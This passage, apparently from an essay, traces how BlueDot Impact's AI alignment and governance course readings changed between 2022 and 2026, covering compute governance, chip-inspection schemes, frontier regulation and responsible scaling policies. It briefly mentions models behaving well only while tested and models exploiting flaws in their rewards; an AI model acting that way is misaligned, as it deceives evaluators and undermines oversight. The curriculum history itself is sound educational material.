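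The redesign had compressed most of the old course's case for worrying about AI into Session 2. The cuts may well have gone too far, but participants might have been just as confused in 2023, and nobody has comparable ratings for that year. BlueDot blamed the confusion on unclear learning objectives and did not mention the classic readings that had been cut.

One facilitator went further, suggesting that the course's techniques did not help people understand how to tackle the fundamental problems of alignment. BlueDot reported this criticism but did not respond to it. The criticism resembles the argument for agent foundations research, and better explanations of RLHF or interpretability would not address it.

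The plan for October was to make "further and more significant changes" to session 2 so that the danger was clearer. The core readings on the preserved page fit that aim and include BlueDot's article on the risks of AI and Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, though it is impossible to tell which readings were new in October. In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a blog post from that December, a participant found the opening of Karnofsky's piece "over-dramatic" and off-putting, but thought its picture of companies chasing market share despite warnings from safety advocates was realistic enough. The participant came away more convinced that countries outside the EU needed stronger AI policies. The session did convey to at least this participant that AI could end in disaster, but the lesson they drew was about regulation, and the course was meant to produce alignment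 researchers.

BlueDot Impact has since replaced the alignment course with *Technical AI Safety*. As of late 2026, this is a free 30-hour course for researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers, who can take it over six days or six weeks. Projects have moved to a separate programme. Some of the 2024 readings remain: *Unit 1* still has Cotra's article, now next to a piece on recent models that exploit flaws in their rewards, and *Unit 2* still has the video about GPT-2. The main techniques BlueDot advertises don't include agent foundations, but they do include RLHF, interpretability, scalable oversight, evaluations and red-teaming (testing what models can do and trying to make them misbehave), and AI control, which it considered dropping in 2024.

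## How did the governance readings change?

The first reading list for the governance course is missing. In late 2021 an organiser announced the course in a forum post, *AI Governance Course*, promising eight weeks of readings, discussions and speaker sessions, plus a four-week project. The post originally included more about the curriculum, but the organiser later deleted most of the text as outdated, and searches have found no other copy.

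The alignment list of late 2022 had two core readings on governance. In the first, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that much of the value of research lay in building a field of experts who could advise on important decisions when they came. He also warned of "structural" risks, in which AI makes the world more dangerous without being misused or malfunctioning, for instance by making nuclear deterrence less stable. The second was Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation failures. For example, two states may fight even though both would prefer a deal, because neither can credibly promise to keep the deal once it has the upper hand.

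Ngo said these readings were about strategy and field-building, and referred anyone who wanted to evaluate individual policies to the governance track. The missing list therefore probably had more on policy than these two texts suggest.

The other clue is the 2023 governance list, for which Reynolds recorded the year of each text. The organisers wrote six of its core readings themselves in 2022, though possibly some of them after that year's course. Four of the six were about careers or the kinds of work the field needed, and another was an overview of how governments work and cooperate.

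The sixth, on "extreme global vulnerability", contained the argument that shaped much of the 2023 course. According to a summary by TYPE III AUDIO, which recorded the readings, a single organisation could cause a catastrophe by deploying a dangerous system, even if it means well and most other decision-makers act responsibly. It might misjudge the danger, or cut corners because it expects whoever deploys first to take all the gains. If this is right, a country can't make itself safe just by regulating its own companies.

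One podcast title also reflects an older order of the readings. It places the sections on international security and ideal governance from Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in "Week 4", but the 2023 course had the agenda in week 7.

### The 2023 course

BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* sets out most of the course as a chain of reasoning. Standards and regulation could reduce the risks from the most advanced AI, but some states might not regulate. A "cautious coalition" of countries could respond by staying ahead of those states, using export controls on chips, information security and immigration policy. It could also try to bring in more countries through treaties that let inspectors check compliance without exposing secrets.

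Session 1 was on machine learning, and session 2 introduced the risks. Participants read about how AI might worsen older dangers such as bioterrorism and war, and saw some of the same examples of misspecified rewards as the alignment students. Session 3 covered why safety is hard to achieve. In one reading, Holden Karnofsky argued that safety is hard even to measure, because a system may behave well only while people are testing it.

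#### Standards, licences and tests

The central reading of session 4 was *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, published in July 2023, the month the course began. They define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is difficult to prevent once a model is in use, and copies can spread widely.

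Anderljung and colleagues propose that governments help develop safety standards, require developers to register and report what they are doing, and give regulators ways to enforce the standards. Regulators might fine developers, or require a licence to deploy or even train a frontier model. The standards would include assessing risks before release, letting outsiders scrutinise the model and monitoring it afterwards. Licensing is the strongest of these tools and the easiest to object to, because large companies can afford the paperwork and may end up influencing the regulator.

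All of this depends on knowing which models are dangerous. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, distinguishes between whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people, and how inclined it is to do so. Developers would use evaluations of both to decide whether to continue training the model, whether to release it and how tightly to secure it.

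Karnofsky's point from the week before is a serious problem for the second question and a smaller one for the first. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt may only mean the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

#### Chips as a lever

Session 5 covered countries that might not adopt such rules. Lennart Heim's introduction to compute governance explains why chips are convenient to control. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and use a lot of electricity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government that knows where the chips are has some idea of who could train a frontier model. A government that controls chip exports can limit who trains one. These controls become less effective over time, though, if better algorithms let developers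 train an equally capable model on fewer chips.

The same session included Karnofsky's comparison of AI deployment to a race through a minefield and a reading on competition for technical talent, which was the immigration part of the plan.

In session 6, participants read Yonadav Shavit's proposal for checking that countries keep an agreement on large training runs. (The title, *What Does It Take To Catch a Chinchilla?*, refers to a DeepMind language model.) It has three parts:

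1. **Snapshots.** Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the neural network the chip is working on.
2. **Training records.** The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove to an inspector how it produced the network in the snapshot, and that the run followed the rules.
3. **Chip tracking.** Governments monitor the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large secret stock of chips.

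Inspectors would only need to look at a sample, because a large run occupies many chips for a long time. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, an inspector who picked 300 of the country's chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. Shavit also wanted developers to be able to prove compliance without handing over their models or data. Another reading in the session, by Ben Garfinkel, surveyed cryptographic methods that might help with this kind of problem.

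The scheme was far from usable. It would need new chip features, and states would have to let inspectors in. BlueDot Impact's editors introduced a shorter version in *Unit 7*, the governance page of the 2023 alignment course. They called it the most coherent plan of its kind so far, but added that much policy work remained.

#### Everything else

Session 7 collected ideas that did not fit the chain. The core readings on BlueDot Impact's equivalent page for the governance course, *Unit 7*, include 12 policy ideas for the United States and an essay by Katja Grace arguing that people had dismissed slowing AI down too quickly. They also include the charter in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and OpenAI's announcement of a new company structure that capped investors' profits. Session 8 was about careers, with separate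 guides to US, European and China-related work.

### What 2024 added

BlueDot Impact scheduled rounds of the redesigned governance course for April and August 2024. The best surviving outline, BlueDot's *AI Governance (2024-2025)*, shows that the redesign dropped much of the old structure.

| Session | 2023 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | How AI systems work |
| 2 | Potential catastrophic risks | The promise and perils of AI |
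| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | Foundations of AI governance |
| 4 | Standards and regulations | The AI policy toolkit |
| 5 | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | How AI is governed today |
| 6 | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | Governance at frontier AI companies |
| 7 | Additional proposals | Proposals to govern AI |
| 8 | Career advice | Contributing to AI governance |

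Since these pages include later edits, the course podcast is a better guide to what people read in 2024. BlueDot added readings to it a few at a time during the spring round. The episode list from BlueDot Impact (2024) begins in mid-April with texts on what AI might achieve, including a McKinsey report on economic growth and an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 2023 core list had nothing like these. Readings on risk and alignment followed in late April, then policy tools in early May. The order of sessions differed slightly from the order on the preserved page. An episode note places an overview of catastrophic risks in session 3, which is about governance on the preserved page.

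On 13 May, BlueDot added nine episodes about existing policy:

- **United States:** a summary of federal AI policy, and a fact sheet on President Biden's executive order of October 2023.
- **Other governments:** a summary of the EU's AI Act, a British policy paper, and a Carnegie Endowment report on how China makes its AI rules.
- **International:** principles from the OECD and UNESCO, and the declaration that governments signed at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley in November 2023.
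- **Worldwide trends:** the policy chapter of Stanford's annual AI report.

BlueDot explained that it gave China a fuller treatment because participants would know less about how policy is made there.

So the session on current governance, or a very similar one, existed by spring 2024. Its core readings changed later. On the preserved page, BlueDot Impact makes all nine texts optional and assigns a survey of the regulatory landscape, a global tracker of AI laws, a comparison of governance strategies, and an article about SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so the article can't have been in the spring list and could have been added to the August round only after that round had started.

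The policy toolkit also introduced resilience, or preparing society to withstand AI harms that nobody managed to prevent. In early May, BlueDot Impact called resilience an "under-discussed lever" when explaining why a report on AI and biotechnology was core reading. That report is now optional. By July, BlueDot Impact's podcast included a paper on societal adaptation whose first author was BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi.

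The remaining sessions are harder to date because the podcast reached a US Senate roadmap for AI policy on 22 May and had gone no further by July. Session 6 is mainly about "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a given level of danger, and to holding back if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, just as the 2023 course was ending. BlueDot Impact also assigned readings on these policies in a five-day version of the course that last ran in February 2025, so such readings were probably in use by then.

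Some of the proposals in session 7 were published after the August 2024 round started. The session's page, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, includes *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 call to halt the development of AGI. Session 2 also includes a later reading, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive from October 2024.

### Did the readings follow events?

New events partly explain the change. The 2023 course ended in September, so it could not have assigned the executive order or the Bletchley declaration. Of the nine texts BlueDot added on 13 May 2024, five describe events or data from after the 2023 course. But the OECD principles were adopted in 2019, the UNESCO recommendation in 2021, and the British paper was published in March 2023. The Carnegie report on China appeared in July 2023, as the course was starting. BlueDot could have built a smaller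 session on existing policy that summer, and it listed an article comparing European and Chinese regulation among its optional readings.

The simplest explanation for the rest is that by 2024 there was enough enacted policy to fill a week, and the course added the older documents along with the new ones. A change of audience might also explain it. For 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* lists policymakers first among the people it could help, and someone working in a ministry needs to know current law. But the audience may not have changed much, since *You can now listen to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses* (2023) had already advertised preparation for "research or policy work".

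Some of the new policy also resembled proposals from the 2023 list. Biden's order required companies to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government, similar to the reporting rules Anderljung and colleagues had recommended three months earlier. A participant who had read the paper in July was well prepared to understand the news in October, though the similarity doesn't show that the paper caused the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the fact sheet is still among the optional readings for "How AI is governed today".

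Proposals still had their own session, and several older texts stayed in the curriculum. *The AI Triad*, which explains machine learning to national security officials in terms of algorithms, data and computing power, moved from session 1 to BlueDot Impact's session 3. BlueDot's historical case studies of technology governance remained core readings. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* went from optional to core, though older readings usually moved the other way. *Frontier AI Regulation* is core in BlueDot Impact's longer version of the toolkit session and absent from a shorter one, so the editors either dropped or restored it at some point.

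Compute governance also stayed, but it went from three core readings across two sessions in 2023 to one in the later proposals session, a 2024 paper that Heim co-wrote. Shavit's scheme is gone. The biggest loss was the argument about a cautious coalition, which had connected the sessions in the middle of the 2023 course. The newer version shows more clearly what governments and companies are doing, but participants have to work out for themselves how the pieces might form a plan.

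### Governance for alignment students

The alignment course had only one week for governance, and its editors changed that week's content each time. In 2022 the core readings were on strategy, by Dafoe and Clifton. In 2023 Dafoe's work stayed in the core readings and Clifton's became optional, and BlueDot Impact asked participants to be able to explain why the practical topics of compute governance, information security and model evaluation might matter.

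The reading on information security explained that rules on the company that trained a model do not bind someone who steals it, which affects most of the other proposals. Other new readings argued that governments should monitor AI development and listed the legal powers the US government could use. Even so, the editors wrote that "relatively little work" had gone into implementing policies, and that they preferred to teach principles.

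The switch to "technical governance" in March 2024 suited the participants, many of whom were engineers who could build tests or monitoring tools more easily than draft a law. It also brought into the alignment course an argument already present in the governance course, where *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* had been a reading in the careers session since at least 2023.

The discussions went less well. After the June round, BlueDot Impact reported complaints from some participants and a facilitator that the discussions had been "quite US centric" or had led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor. The complaints were about the discussions, not the readings, and BlueDot did not report how many people shared them. The subject lends itself to a US focus because most of the leading AI companies are American and the US controls exports of the most important chips. But a participant in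 Nairobi or Jakarta, whose government has little say over those controls, also needs to know what that government can do.

BlueDot has since replaced the governance course with *Frontier AI Governance*, a free 40-hour course, and it tells applicants that the course still "draws heavily on US examples". Participants now spend more time debating questions such as whether developers should release the weights of increasingly capable models and who, if anyone, should slow development. In *Face off*, a sample session, they assume that international coordination is possible and compare a moratorium on frontier development with a plan that allows progress under verified safety conditions. They have to find the weakest point of each, and they may reject both if they can name a shared premise they disagree with. The readings include a treaty proposal from MIRI, whose mathematical research used to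 be part of the alignment course. In the last unit, BlueDot asks participants to write down what they now believe, how confident they are, and what they are going to do about it.
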